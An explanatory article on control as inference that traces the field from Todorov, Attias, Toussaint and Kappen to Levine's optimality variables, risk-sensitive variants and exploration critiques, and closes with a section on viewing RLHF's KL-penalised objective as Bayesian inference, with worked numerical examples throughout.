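# Control as inference, and its use in interpreting RLHF and goal-directedness

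## How can choosing an action be turned into inferring one?

Control as inference is a way of finding good actions by computing how probable they are, given that the task succeeds. It joins control theory, the study of how best to steer a system such as a rocket or a robot arm, with Bayesian statistics, a way of working out what is probably true given some evidence. The link goes back to 1960, when Rudolf Kalman found that the same equations solve both kinds of problem for linear systems with Gaussian noise. More general versions followed, most of them between 2003 and 2009. AI safety researchers have since used the mathematics to interpret the reward training of language models and to ask what it means for a system to have goals.

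In *Parallels between sensory and motor information processing*, Emanuel Todorov gives the example of someone who wants to grasp a coffee cup within one second. The control problem is to choose which muscles to activate now so that the fingers end up around the cup. Todorov turns this into an inference problem by supposing that the second has already passed and the hand is on the cup. He treats the grasp as an observation and asks which muscle activations, starting one second ago, led from the starting position to the grasp. The person carries out the answer for the first instant, then repeats the calculation starting from 0.99 seconds before the grasp.

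Many patterns of muscle activity end in a successful grasp, so the imagined observation of success is not enough to infer which one to use. The inference also requires a prior, the probability of each pattern before conditioning on success. Most of what follows depends on the choice of prior.

### The terms

A state is everything about a situation that affects what happens next. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) introduces the subject with the example of a rocket, whose state includes its position, velocity and remaining fuel. An action is what the agent chooses, which in this example is the thrust. A reward is a numerical score for a state and an action, and a cost is a reward with its sign flipped. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

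The value function gives, for each state, the expected total reward still to come if the agent acts as well as possible from there on. If we count costs instead of rewards, it becomes the cost-to-go, v, and lower is better. Richard Bellman's method from the 1950s computes v backwards, setting each state's cost-to-go to the lowest achievable sum of the immediate cost and the expected cost-to-go of the next state. A problem of this kind, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, is called a Markov decision process, or MDP.

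On the statistical side, a prior is the probability of something before the evidence comes in, and a posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule makes the posterior proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that something were true. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution, u, is from another, p:

KL(u‖p) = Σ u(j) · log[ u(j) / p(j) ]

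With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and swapping them generally changes its value. Computing a posterior exactly often takes too much computation, so variational inference takes a manageable family of distributions and finds the member with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior.

### Pretending to have reached the goal

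Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, turned the coffee-cup idea into a planning method. The model covers states and actions over a set number of steps, T. Actions are hidden variables, quantities that nobody observes, and they have priors of their own. The planner knows the starting state, pretends to have observed the goal, and computes the posterior over the actions. According to Toussaint, in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, the plan is then the single most probable sequence:

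a₀, …, a_{T−1} = argmax P(a₀, …, a_{T−1} | x_T = goal)

The most probable actions under this recipe need not be the best ones. A plan's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times its chance of reaching the goal. Suppose plan A has a prior of 0.9 and works one time in five, while plan B has a prior of 0.1 and works nine times in ten. The products are 0.18 and 0.09, so A gets two thirds of the posterior even though B is much the better plan. A uniform prior fixes this problem, but the result is still a fixed list of actions that can't adjust if noise pushes the agent off course partway through.

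Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that Attias's method makes the user fix the total time ad hoc, and that the most probable action sequence does not maximise expected future reward. Todorov added that the inference runs over every combination of states and actions, and a typical movement task has too many of these for the method to be practical.

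### Reward as a chance of success

Toussaint and Storkey's complaint about the fixed time is the more awkward of their two. Toussaint gives the example of a person who walks past an ice cream advertisement and imagines eating one in the future, but at no particular time. Pretending to observe reward at every time step does not help, because the resulting problem is different from maximising expected reward.

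Toussaint and Storkey put the uncertainty about "when" into the model. They draw the horizon T at random, with probability (1−γ)γ^T, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent follows its policy up to step T. At that point a single yes-or-no event happens or fails to happen, and its probability is proportional to the reward for the last state and action. (Rewards have to be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, which loses nothing.) With the rescaled rewards r_T, the overall probability of success under policy π is

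P(success | π) = Σ_T (1−γ)γ^T · E[r_T | π] = (1−γ) · V(π)

where V(π) is the expected discounted reward. The factor (1−γ) is the same for every policy. So the policy that makes success most likely is exactly the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. The proof is this short because a mixture over horizons adds up probabilities in the same way as the return adds up rewards.

This resolves both complaints. The model averages over all horizons, so nobody has to choose one, and the resulting policy is optimal in the ordinary sense for arbitrary reward functions, not just for one goal state.

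One pass of inference is no longer enough, because the best action now depends on what the agent will do later. The algorithm instead alternates between two steps, a standard procedure called expectation maximisation. The first step holds the policy fixed and computes the posterior over states, actions and horizon given success. The second uses that posterior to improve the policy. For a plain MDP with exact inference, the greedy version of this procedure makes the same updates as policy iteration. Toussaint acknowledged that critics could see "a rather fancy, complicated new theory" built around a classical algorithm, but he expected the benefit to come in harder problems, such as those where the agent sees only part of the state.

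The maze experiment in the 2006 paper fits that assessment. On a 100-by-100 grid, where each action had a 0.2 probability of leading to a random move, the inference planner needed far fewer evaluations of the model than value iteration or policy iteration. But it got much of this advantage by using the known starting point to skip irrelevant parts of the maze. Toussaint and Storkey warn against overstating the result, since the older methods could use a similar shortcut.

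The policy in this scheme is a parameter that the algorithm adjusts to make success as likely as possible, so it has no posterior of its own. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) instead treats the policy as a hidden variable and gives each possible policy a posterior weight determined by its expected return. As the rewards are scaled up, the posterior goes from spread out to concentrated, and behaviour becomes nearly deterministic.

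Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey (2006) note in *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs* that the probability of success could instead be made exponential in the reward, but they don't pursue this option. Sergey Levine's "optimality variables" later took this form. Todorov also arrived at exponentials, but by changing the control problem.

### Todorov's linearly solvable problems

The exponential function turns sums into products, so it is the natural way to convert costs, which add up over time, into probabilities, which multiply for independent events. Todorov shows this first in a case without movement, where a person has to produce a certain torque at a joint and has more muscles than joints. The cost is half the squared error in the torque, plus r/2 times the sum of squared muscle activations. To pose this as inference, Todorov gives the activations a Gaussian prior with mean zero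 and variance 1/r, and treats the desired torque as a noisy measurement. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a posterior proportional to exp(−cost), so the most probable activations are the ones with the lowest cost.

Extending this to decisions over time requires a special kind of MDP, which Todorov introduced in 2006 in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*. Its passive dynamics p(j|i) give the probability of moving from state i to state j when nobody intervenes. On a grid, these might be a random walk; for a limb, they would reflect gravity and muscle noise. The controller chooses the transition probabilities u(j|i) directly, rather than choosing from a set of actions, but any move that is impossible under p must stay impossible. It incurs a state cost q(i), which can be any non-negative function, and a control cost KL(u‖p) for deviating from the passive dynamics.

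Bellman's equation for such a problem is

v(i) = q(i) + min over u of Σ_j u(j|i) · { log[ u(j|i) / p(j|i) ] + v(j) }

The 2006 paper solves the minimisation with Lagrange multipliers. Todorov, in the supplementary notes to *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009), has a neater way. Since v(j) is the same as −log exp(−v(j)), the whole expression in braces is a single logarithm, log[ u(j|i) / (p(j|i)·exp(−v(j))) ]. The sum now looks like a KL divergence between u and p·exp(−v), except that the latter does not sum to one. Let c(i) = Σ_j p(j|i)·exp(−v(j)) be what it does sum to. Dividing by c(i), and correcting for having done so, turns the sum into

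KL( u ‖ p·exp(−v)/c(i) ) − log c(i)

Only the first term depends on u, and it reaches its minimum, zero, when the two distributions agree. So the optimal control is

u*(j|i) = p(j|i)·exp(−v(j)) / c(i)

This has the form of Bayes' rule. The passive dynamics are the prior, exp(−v(j)) plays the part of the likelihood, and the controlled dynamics are the posterior. With the optimum put back in, Bellman's equation becomes v(i) = q(i) − log c(i). One substitution finishes the job. Let z(i) = exp(−v(i)), which Todorov calls the desirability of a state. Then

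z(i) = exp(−q(i)) · Σ_j p(j|i)·z(j), or in matrix form z = GPz

where P holds the passive probabilities and G is a diagonal matrix with the entries exp(−q(i)). The minimisation has disappeared and the unknown z enters linearly. One can start with a vector of ones and keep multiplying by GP. In problems that end on reaching a goal state, with the goal reachable from everywhere, this always converges to the right answer. Discounting spoils the linearity, because z then appears on the right raised to the power of the discount factor.

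Suppose the system can move from its current state to one of two next states, each with passive probability 0.5, and their costs-to-go are 1 and 3. Their desirabilities are exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(−3) = 0.050, which rescale to controlled probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The KL cost of that shift is 0.33 nats and the expected cost-to-go is 1.24, for a total of 1.57. The formula −log c gives the same total, because c is the average of the two desirabilities, 0.209, and −log 0.209 is 1.57.

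Compare the obvious alternatives. Leaving the system alone costs nothing in control but 2.00 in expectation. Forcing it into the better state every time costs log 2, or 0.69, in control, plus 1, which makes 1.69. The best control therefore keeps some randomness, because removing the last of it costs more than it saves. (The order of the KL divergence matters here too. Measured from the passive odds to the controlled ones, it would be 0.43 instead of 0.33.)

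### What the linear form buys, and what it costs

A linear equation is well suited to learning from experience. Each time the system moves from i to j with state cost q, Z-learning, the algorithm in Todorov's 2006 paper, moves its estimate of z(i) towards exp(−q)·z(j). Unlike Q-learning, the standard method for ordinary MDPs, it doesn't have to search for a best action or store a value for each one. Todorov compared the two algorithms on pairs of grid-world problems, one linearly solvable and one an ordinary MDP, with identical optimal value functions. Both algorithms ran under the same random policy, with learning rates tuned separately. They converged equally fast on the small grid, but Z-learning was clearly faster on the larger one.

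That is decent evidence that the structure helps in problems that have it. We can't conclude much from it about learning in general, because Todorov constructed every test problem to have a solution of the required form, and he notes that Q-learning would do better with a less random policy.

This approach is limited by the kind of control it assumes. Todorov describes his controller as able to rescale the transition probabilities "in any way it wishes", except that it cannot make impossible moves possible. In the example above, the controller raised a probability from 0.5 to 0.88. It could not have done so if the 0.5 had come from the toss of someone else's coin. Most real agents choose from a set of actions, each with its own fixed uncertainty about what comes next.

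One can often approximate an ordinary MDP with a linearly solvable problem in which each original action has the same cost and effects, solve that problem, and then pick the real action nearest to the solution. Todorov (2009) tested this in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* on a machine-repair problem with 100 levels of wear and ten levels of spending on repairs. The resulting policy did 0.9% worse than the optimum, while a random policy did 64% worse. The result is encouraging for similar problems, but Todorov had no theoretical bound on the error, so it does not guarantee similar accuracy on others.

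### The whole problem as one divergence

Todorov's KL divergence appears one step at a time, inside Bellman's equation. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, took the same class of problems and wrote the entire cost as a single divergence between distributions over trajectories. Let x stand for a whole path through the states, p(x) for its probability under the passive dynamics and u(x) for its probability under control. The total expected cost is

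C(u) = KL(u‖p) + E_u[ Σ_t q(x_t) ]

and the same completion trick as before gives the minimum:

u*(x) = p(x)·exp(−Σ_t q(x_t)) / Z, with cost −log Z

Z is the average of exp(−total state cost) over uncontrolled paths. The optimal cost can therefore be computed from an average over what would happen without any control. Kappen and colleagues rightly call this surprising. The action to take now is the first step of u*, and finding it requires summing the probabilities of all the continuations.

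This is a standard inference problem, so standard approximations can be used. Kappen and colleagues applied belief propagation to a version of the stag hunt, a game in which a hunter can catch a hare alone but needs a partner to catch a stag. With ten hunters on a grid of 400 cells, there are about 10²⁶ joint positions, far too many to enumerate, yet the approximation found sensible plans. The hunters' behavior depended on the temperature β, which sets the weight on the KL term. At β = 10, departures from a random walk were heavily penalized, and all the hunters went for hares. When β was lowered to 0.1, the rewards outweighed this penalty, and the hunters paired up for stags wherever they could reach them in time.

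Path integral control, which Kappen developed in 2005 for continuous systems, is a special case. Suppose noise and control act on the system through the same channels. Over a short time dt, the passive and controlled dynamics are then two Gaussians with the same spread, and the control u shifts the mean. In one dimension, with noise variance ν per unit time, the KL divergence between them is u²dt/(2ν). Summing this over a path gives the quadratic energy cost familiar to engineers. Blumenthal and colleagues trace the general version to Girsanov's theorem, which describes how the probabilities of random paths change when a drift is added. The match requires the control cost to be low exactly where the noise is large. The method gets its name because sums over trajectories become integrals over paths.

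Toussaint and Storkey's method accepts any reward that depends on state and action, and it keeps the transition probabilities fixed, but it has to iterate. KL control finds the answer in a single backward pass, but it requires a cost of a particular form and a controller that optimises the transition probabilities themselves. Kappen and colleagues acknowledge that many control problems don't meet these requirements.

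Recent work states control and estimation as one result. Hammoud (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation*, writes about the methods that forecasters use to combine a model of the weather with noisy measurements. For any distribution u over paths (with finite costs), the identity is

E_u[ Σ_t q(x_t) ] + KL(u‖p) = KL(u‖u*) − log Z

In the control problem, q is a cost and u* is the best controlled behaviour. If q(x_t) is minus the log-probability of the measurement at time t given the state x_t, then u* is the Bayesian posterior over the weather's path, and Z is the probability of the measurements. The version for a single time step gives filtering, which estimates the present state from the data so far. Variational inference is the case where u has to come from a limited family, and minimising the left-hand side picks the member closest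 to u*.

According to Hammoud, a policy can produce u* if the dynamics are deterministic, or if the actions can reshape the transitions as Todorov's controller does. With fixed, noisy transitions it generally cannot, because conditioning on a good outcome changes the odds of the noise as well as the odds of the actions, and the agent controls only the actions.

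## When does assuming success lead to the right actions?

Conditioning on success distorts the probabilities of random outcomes in the environment, so it should do no harm when the environment is deterministic. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) set out the model that most people now mean by control as inference, and worked out what it optimises in both deterministic and stochastic environments.

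### Optimality variables and soft values

Levine adds an invented yes-or-no event O_t, called an optimality variable, to every time step. Its probability is

p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp( r(s_t, a_t) )

A reward of 0 makes the event certain, and a reward of −2 gives it a probability of 0.14. (Rewards have to be zero or less for this to work, but one can always subtract the largest possible reward from all of them.) The agent then conditions on all the events having happened. Their probabilities multiply, so the rewards add up in the exponent, and the posterior over trajectories τ is

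p(τ | O_{1:T} = 1) ∝ [ p(s_1) · Π_t p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) ] · exp( Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) )

The bracketed term is the probability that the dynamics produce this trajectory, given its actions. The prior over actions is uniform, so it drops out. Assuming a uniform prior loses no generality, since any other prior can go into the reward.

To get a policy from the posterior, we work backwards from the last step. Let b_t(s, a) be the probability that every event from step t onwards happens, starting from state s and action a. At the last step this is exp(r). Before that,

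b_t(s, a) = exp( r(s, a) ) · Σ_{s'} p(s' | s, a) · b_{t+1}(s')

where b(s) is the sum of b(s, a) over actions, leaving out a constant. The usual name for these quantities is backward messages. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given future success is b(s, a)/b(s). Levine then takes logarithms, Q = log b(s, a) and V = log b(s), which gives

V(s) = log Σ_a exp( Q(s, a) ) and π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

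Q and V behave like the value functions of ordinary control, except that V is a soft maximum over actions. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 3, V is 3.13, slightly above the larger value. If the Q-values are 10 and 30, V is almost exactly 30.

When the dynamics are deterministic, each action has one possible next state and the recursion becomes Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s'). This is Bellman's equation with the soft maximum in place of the hard one. To see what it optimises, take the KL divergence from the trajectories of some policy π to the posterior. The dynamics cancel, and what remains is a constant minus

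E[ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) + H(π(·|s_t)) ]

where H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's choices are. A policy can match the posterior exactly here, so exact inference finds the policy with the highest total of reward and entropy. Maximising this total is known as maximum entropy reinforcement learning. With a temperature, the probability of success becomes exp(r/β) and the entropy term gets a weight of β. As β goes to zero, the entropy stops mattering and ordinary optimal control returns.

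### Planning on good luck

With chance in the dynamics, the same recursion in logarithms is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp( V(s') ) ]

Bellman's equation uses the plain average of V(s') here. The average of exponentials gives far more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones.

Suppose an agent has two actions, neither with an immediate reward. The safe one leads to a state with value −1. The risky one leads to a value of 0 or −10 with equal odds, so it is worth −5 on average. Exact inference scores the risky action at log(0.5·exp(0) + 0.5·exp(−10)) = −0.69. This is higher than the safe action's −1, so the agent takes the risky action 58% of the time.

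The −0.69 comes from a penalty for changing the coin's odds in the agent's planning. If the agent took the risky action and succeeded, the coin almost certainly landed well, because the posterior odds of the good state are about 22,000 to 1. As Levine explains, the agent plans as if it could shift the dynamics towards these odds, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the true dynamics. The penalty for loading a fair coin almost completely is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Todorov's controller would incur the same penalty, but it really can change the odds.

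Lowering the temperature β makes the agent more optimistic. The score becomes r + β·log E[exp(V(s')/β)], and its second term approaches the value of the best possible next state as β goes to zero. At β = 0.1, the agent in the example takes the risky action 99.99% of the time. This limit recovers ordinary control in a deterministic world, but in a random one it produces an agent that considers only the best case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature".

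### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's correction is to forbid the agent from touching the dynamics. Let q(τ) be a distribution over trajectories built from the true transition probabilities and a policy π that is free to vary. Jensen's inequality, which puts the logarithm of an average at or above the average of the logarithms, gives

log p(O_{1:T} = 1) ≥ E_q[ log p(τ, O_{1:T} = 1) − log q(τ) ]

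Both terms on the right contain the log-probabilities of the transitions. These cancel because q uses the true dynamics, and the right-hand side reduces (up to a constant) to

E_q[ Σ_t ( r(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t) ) ]

This is the evidence lower bound, and it is again expected reward plus entropy, now with chance in the dynamics. It can be maximised one step at a time from the end. At the last step, the expected value of r − log π equals V minus the KL divergence from π to exp(r − V), so the best policy is exp(r − V) and the step is worth V. One step earlier, the future therefore contributes the plain average of V(s'). Continuing backwards gives the soft Bellman equation:

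Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s') ], with V(s) = log Σ_a exp( Q(s, a) )

In the example, the risky action now scores −5, and the agent takes it 2% of the time. The two sides of the bound still differ by 0.84 nats because the coin is biased in the posterior, and no policy can change the coin's odds.

When outcomes depend on chance, control is therefore equivalent to variational inference, and only with an added modelling choice. In the probability model, the agent's actions and the coin are both hidden variables that success is evidence about, and nothing distinguishes them. The modeller knows that the agent controls its actions but not the coin, and sensibly builds this into the family of distributions that q may come from. Assuming success and inferring the actions is therefore not enough on its own to produce the right behaviour.

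The result also differs from ordinary control whenever the temperature is above zero. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* has an example in which one action ends the episode with a reward of 1, while the other gives no reward and has a 50% chance of returning the agent to the same choice. No trajectory has a total reward above 1, but at temperature 1 the soft value of the state is 1.6, because each return to the choice adds entropy. The agent takes the rewarded action only 55% of the time.

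### Which control problem each version solves

Holding the true dynamics fixed corrects the policy only if the KL divergence is also taken in the right order, as Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*. Minimising the divergence from the policy's trajectories to the posterior gives Levine's corrected policy, but minimising it from the posterior to the policy's trajectories gives the optimistic policy again, which takes the risky action 58% of the time.

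Bhole and colleagues explain the different versions with a single problem, in which an optimiser chooses both a policy and a set of imagined transition probabilities. It is penalised for moving the policy away from a baseline and, separately, for moving the transitions away from the true ones. If the transitions are fixed, the optimiser maximises expected reward minus the policy penalty. If it can change both and the two penalties have equal weight, the solution is the exact posterior policy. If only changes to the transitions are penalised, the result is risk-seeking control, which maximises log E[exp(total reward)] and so values a gamble above its average reward. If an imagined opponent picks the transitions to hurt the agent, the problem becomes risk-averse.

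Searching for the policy that makes Levine's success events most probable also leads to risk-seeking control. Toussaint and Storkey got ordinary control from the same kind of search because their probability of success is proportional to the reward. Levine's is exponential in the reward, so the policy that maximizes its average need not maximize the average reward.

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, had already placed the exact posterior policy on a scale of attitudes to risk. They replaced the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family that contains it as the case of order 1. With order 1 + η and the dynamics fixed, the score of an action becomes

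Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (1/η) · log E[ exp( −η · V(s') ) ]

For small η, the objective is approximately the expected cost plus η/2 times the variance of the cost, where the cost includes the log-probability of the actions. A positive η penalises variance and a negative η rewards it. The formula becomes the soft Bellman equation as η goes to 0 and exact inference as η falls to −1.

Applied to the safe and risky actions above, at temperature 1, the versions compare as follows:

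| Method | Control problem it solves | Score of the risky action | How often the agent takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that makes success most probable | Risk-seeking control | −0.69 | Always |
| Exact posterior over actions | Risk-seeking control with a soft policy | −0.69 | 58% |
| Variational inference with fixed dynamics (KL, policy to posterior) | Expected reward plus entropy | −5.00 | 2% |
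| The same with Rényi divergence of order 2 | Risk-averse control with a soft policy | −9.31 | 0.02% |

When the dynamics are deterministic, η makes no difference. Ito and Kashima stress that this is not obvious, because a soft policy makes the trajectory random even when the dynamics are deterministic.

The scale carries over to continuous time. Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, prove this for systems in which noise and control act through the same channels, a condition that Kappen's path integral method also requires. In their result, the weight on the control cost is inversely proportional to the order of the divergence, so going from order 1 to order 2 to get a more cautious controller also halves that weight, unless the other settings are adjusted.

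Bhole and colleagues also describe how to recover the classical problems while keeping the temperature above zero. The method solves the soft problem, uses the resulting policy as the new prior, and repeats. Each round improves the original objective or leaves it unchanged. In the example, the corrected method takes the risky action 2% of the time after one round and 0.03% after two. Iterating exact inference instead increases how often it takes the risky action, from 58% to 96% after ten rounds, because each round then improves the risk-seeking objective.

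How much this matters in practice depends on how random the problem is. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) argue that planning when outcomes are random is a distinct type of inference, with an entropy term that counts uncertainty about the next state but not randomness in the actions. They generated 5,000 small random problems with different amounts of chance and compared their approximate planner with exact versions of the standard kinds of inference. Their planner beat all of them on very noisy problems, but inferring the most probable plan did better when the problem was nearly deterministic.

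They also used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, four of which were nearly deterministic. On those four, their method was only competitive with the best older methods. Domains with so little randomness are a weak test of whether a method handles chance correctly.

### Uncertainty about the environment itself

All of this assumes that the agent knows the odds, but in reinforcement learning it usually has to discover them. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that Levine's framework leaves out uncertainty about the odds. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, uses a biased coin to distinguish this uncertainty from the randomness of outcomes. Repeated flips teach us the coin's bias but never make the next flip less random, so only uncertainty about the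 odds gives an agent a reason to explore.

O'Donoghue and colleagues' counterexample has one state and N actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 always gives +2 or always gives −2, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. Every other action gives 0.999. A sensible agent tries action 2 once and then stays with whichever action is best. If action 2 gives −2, trying it yields 3 less than action 1 would have, so the expected loss is 1.5. This expected shortfall relative to an agent that knew action 2's reward from the start is called regret.

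Soft Q-learning applies the soft Bellman equation to estimated rewards, so it uses only the average value of action 2, which is 0. With 100 actions, it tries action 2 about once in 270 attempts at a temperature of 1, and about once in two million at a temperature of 0.1. Its regret grows in proportion to N at the best temperature, and typically exponentially at others. Thompson sampling, which draws an environment at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were the true one, has a regret of 2 for any N.

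The invented probability of "optimality" is badly wrong here. Action 2 has a 50% chance of being the best action, and the 98 actions that pay 0.999 have no chance, yet soft Q-learning is more likely to choose any one of them than action 2.

K-learning fixes this by weighting each action by the average of exp(Q/β) over the agent's beliefs about the environment, where Q is the action's true but unknown value. The same formula was too optimistic about the coin. Here the optimism is useful because the agent can try an action it is unsure about and stop taking it if it turns out to be bad, whereas flipping a fair coin more times doesn't make the next flip any less uncertain. With the temperature β set to 0.1, action 2 now scores 1.93 instead of 0, and the agent takes it 99% of the time at the first attempt.

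In larger problems, K-learning uses an upper bound that is easier to compute:

K(s, a) = E[r(s, a)] + σ² / (2β·n(s, a)) + E[ V(s') ]

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and σ is a constant that reflects the agent's initial uncertainty. V is the soft maximum of K at temperature β. The only differences from soft Q-learning are the bonus for rarely tried actions and a temperature schedule. O'Donoghue proved that, with these changes, the algorithm has a regret bound within a factor of the episode length of the best possible bound, ignoring logarithms. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' counterexample, its regret is at most 2.2.

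Another test used DeepSea, a grid in which the agent earns a reward only by moving right at every step, with a small penalty for each move right. Learning times for K-learning and Thompson sampling grew modestly with the size of the grid, while soft Q-learning did not scale to larger grids. Versions with small neural networks showed the same pattern.

The objection doesn't affect Levine's equivalence, which concerns a known environment. It does count against one of the advantages Levine lists for the framework, that maximising entropy gives a natural exploration strategy. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that the popular algorithms perform very well where exploration isn't the main difficulty, and in 2020 they left open whether K-learning would scale to large problems.

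Replacing the invented probabilities with true ones isn't enough either. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) describes a chain of L states with an unknown reward of +1 or −1 at the far end and a small penalty for each step towards it. At each state, the probability that continuing is optimal is one half. An agent that continues with this correct probability, choosing independently at each state, will usually stop before the end. It needs on the order of 2^L episodes to reach the end, as does soft Q-learning.

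The agent should instead compute how likely an action is to be optimal given that the steps leading to it were optimal too. Taking even one step along the chain is optimal only if the reward is +1, so an agent that takes the first step continues to the end. It needs two episodes on average to get there. Computing these conditional probabilities is intractable in most problems, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with a variational method called VAPOR, which reaches the end of the chain in the first episode.

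## Is RLHF a form of Bayesian inference?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of texts. Developers first train a reward model, which scores texts, to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. They then adjust a pretrained language model, called the base model, so that its texts score highly without moving too far from its original behaviour. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this second stage is approximate Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

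RLHF is an easy case for control as inference. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice simply extends the text. The environment has no randomness for the posterior to distort, so we can treat the whole text x as a single action, and the exact posterior is also the optimal policy. This equivalence holds exactly for the objective, but how well it describes a trained model depends on how close training gets to the optimum.

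### From reward to a target distribution

Suppose first that training only maximises the expected reward, E_q[r(x)], where q is the model's distribution over texts. The best q then gives all the probability to the text with the highest reward or, if several texts tie, divides it among them in any way. Korbak and colleagues call this outcome distribution collapse, and point out that better exploration or a perfect reward model would not change the optimum. They cite cases in translation, dialogue and code generation where reward maximisation made texts less fluent and less varied.

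They add that we wouldn't want a model to produce only the best text even if the reward were perfect, because a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is and the single most probable output is often a poor one. Other alignment researchers dispute this claim for models meant to make decisions.

RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model π0:

J(q) = E_q[ r(x) ] − β·KL(q‖π0)

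The best q is now the target distribution,

π*(x) = π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β) over all texts. To prove this, write out the divergence from q to the target:

KL(q‖π*) = E_q[ log q(x) − log π0(x) − r(x)/β ] + log Z = KL(q‖π0) − E_q[r(x)]/β + log Z

The first two terms on the right are −J(q)/β. Rearranging gives

J(q) = β·[ log Z − KL(q‖π*) ]

Z doesn't depend on q, so maximising J is the same as minimising the divergence from q to the target π*. If q can be any distribution, the minimum is zero, reached when q equals π*. If q is limited to what a particular neural network can represent, the minimisation is variational inference. The algebra is the same as in KL control, with texts in place of paths.

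Take three possible texts with rewards of 0, 1 and 2:

| Text | Base probability | Reward | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.5 | Target at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.0000 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.0001 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.9999 |

At β = 1, Z is 0.6 + 0.3·e + 0.1·e² = 2.15, so the highest possible J is log 2.15, or 0.77. Leaving the base model unchanged gives a J of 0.50. Always writing C gets a reward of 2 but a penalty of log 10, or 2.30, so J is −0.30.

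In Bayesian terms, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood. Halving β squares it, which has the same effect as observing the same evidence twice. If r(x) is the log-probability that x is inoffensive and β is 1, the target distribution is exactly the base model conditioned on being inoffensive. An ordinary reward score isn't the log-probability of any event, so the developer decides how strong the evidence is by choosing β.

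### Choosing the target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues think the main advantage of the Bayesian view is that it separates two decisions: which distribution the model ought to have, and how to get samples from it. Exponentiating a reward is only one way to make the first decision. To ban curse words, for instance, one can use

π*(x) = π0(x)·b(x) / Z

where b(x) is 1 if x contains no curse word and 0 if it does. Every clean text then keeps its probability relative to other clean texts.

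Sampling from this target requires no training. One can sample from the base model, discard any text that contains a curse word, and try again. The same method works for graded rewards if one keeps each text with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. In the three-text example, this takes 3.4 attempts on average at β = 1 and 6.6 at β = 0.5. Training takes more compute at the start, but each later sample then takes little. Separating the target from the way it is approximated also helps diagnose bad results, which can come from a target that fails to capture people's preferences or from a poor approximation to a good target.

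Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, used sampling to approximate the posterior for agents built on models such as GPT-5.1, which they could use but not retrain. Their method runs 15 copies of an agent in parallel. At chosen steps, a smaller trained model estimates how much more reward each copy will earn, and the method tends to drop the unpromising copies and duplicate the promising ones. With exact estimates and unlimited copies, this would produce samples from the posterior.

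On a set of simulated science tasks, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.25 with a single run, 0.62 with the best of 15 independent runs and 0.67 with the new method, so most of the gain came from having 15 attempts. On a crafting game with GPT-5.1, the method did worse than the best of 15 independent runs (0.79 against 0.89). Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the method dropping some good runs early. They also kept the highest-scoring run at the end instead of drawing one from the posterior. Their results are therefore decent evidence that the posterior is a useful guide for designing a search, but they provide little evidence about posterior sampling itself.

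When agents use tools, the outcome also depends on chance again. Hwang and colleagues include the environment's randomness in the prior, so their posterior favours lucky runs. A sampler can reproduce this by discarding unlucky runs, but a trained policy can't, because it has no control over the environment's randomness, just as Levine's agent couldn't change the odds of a coin.

### What explains RLHF's success?

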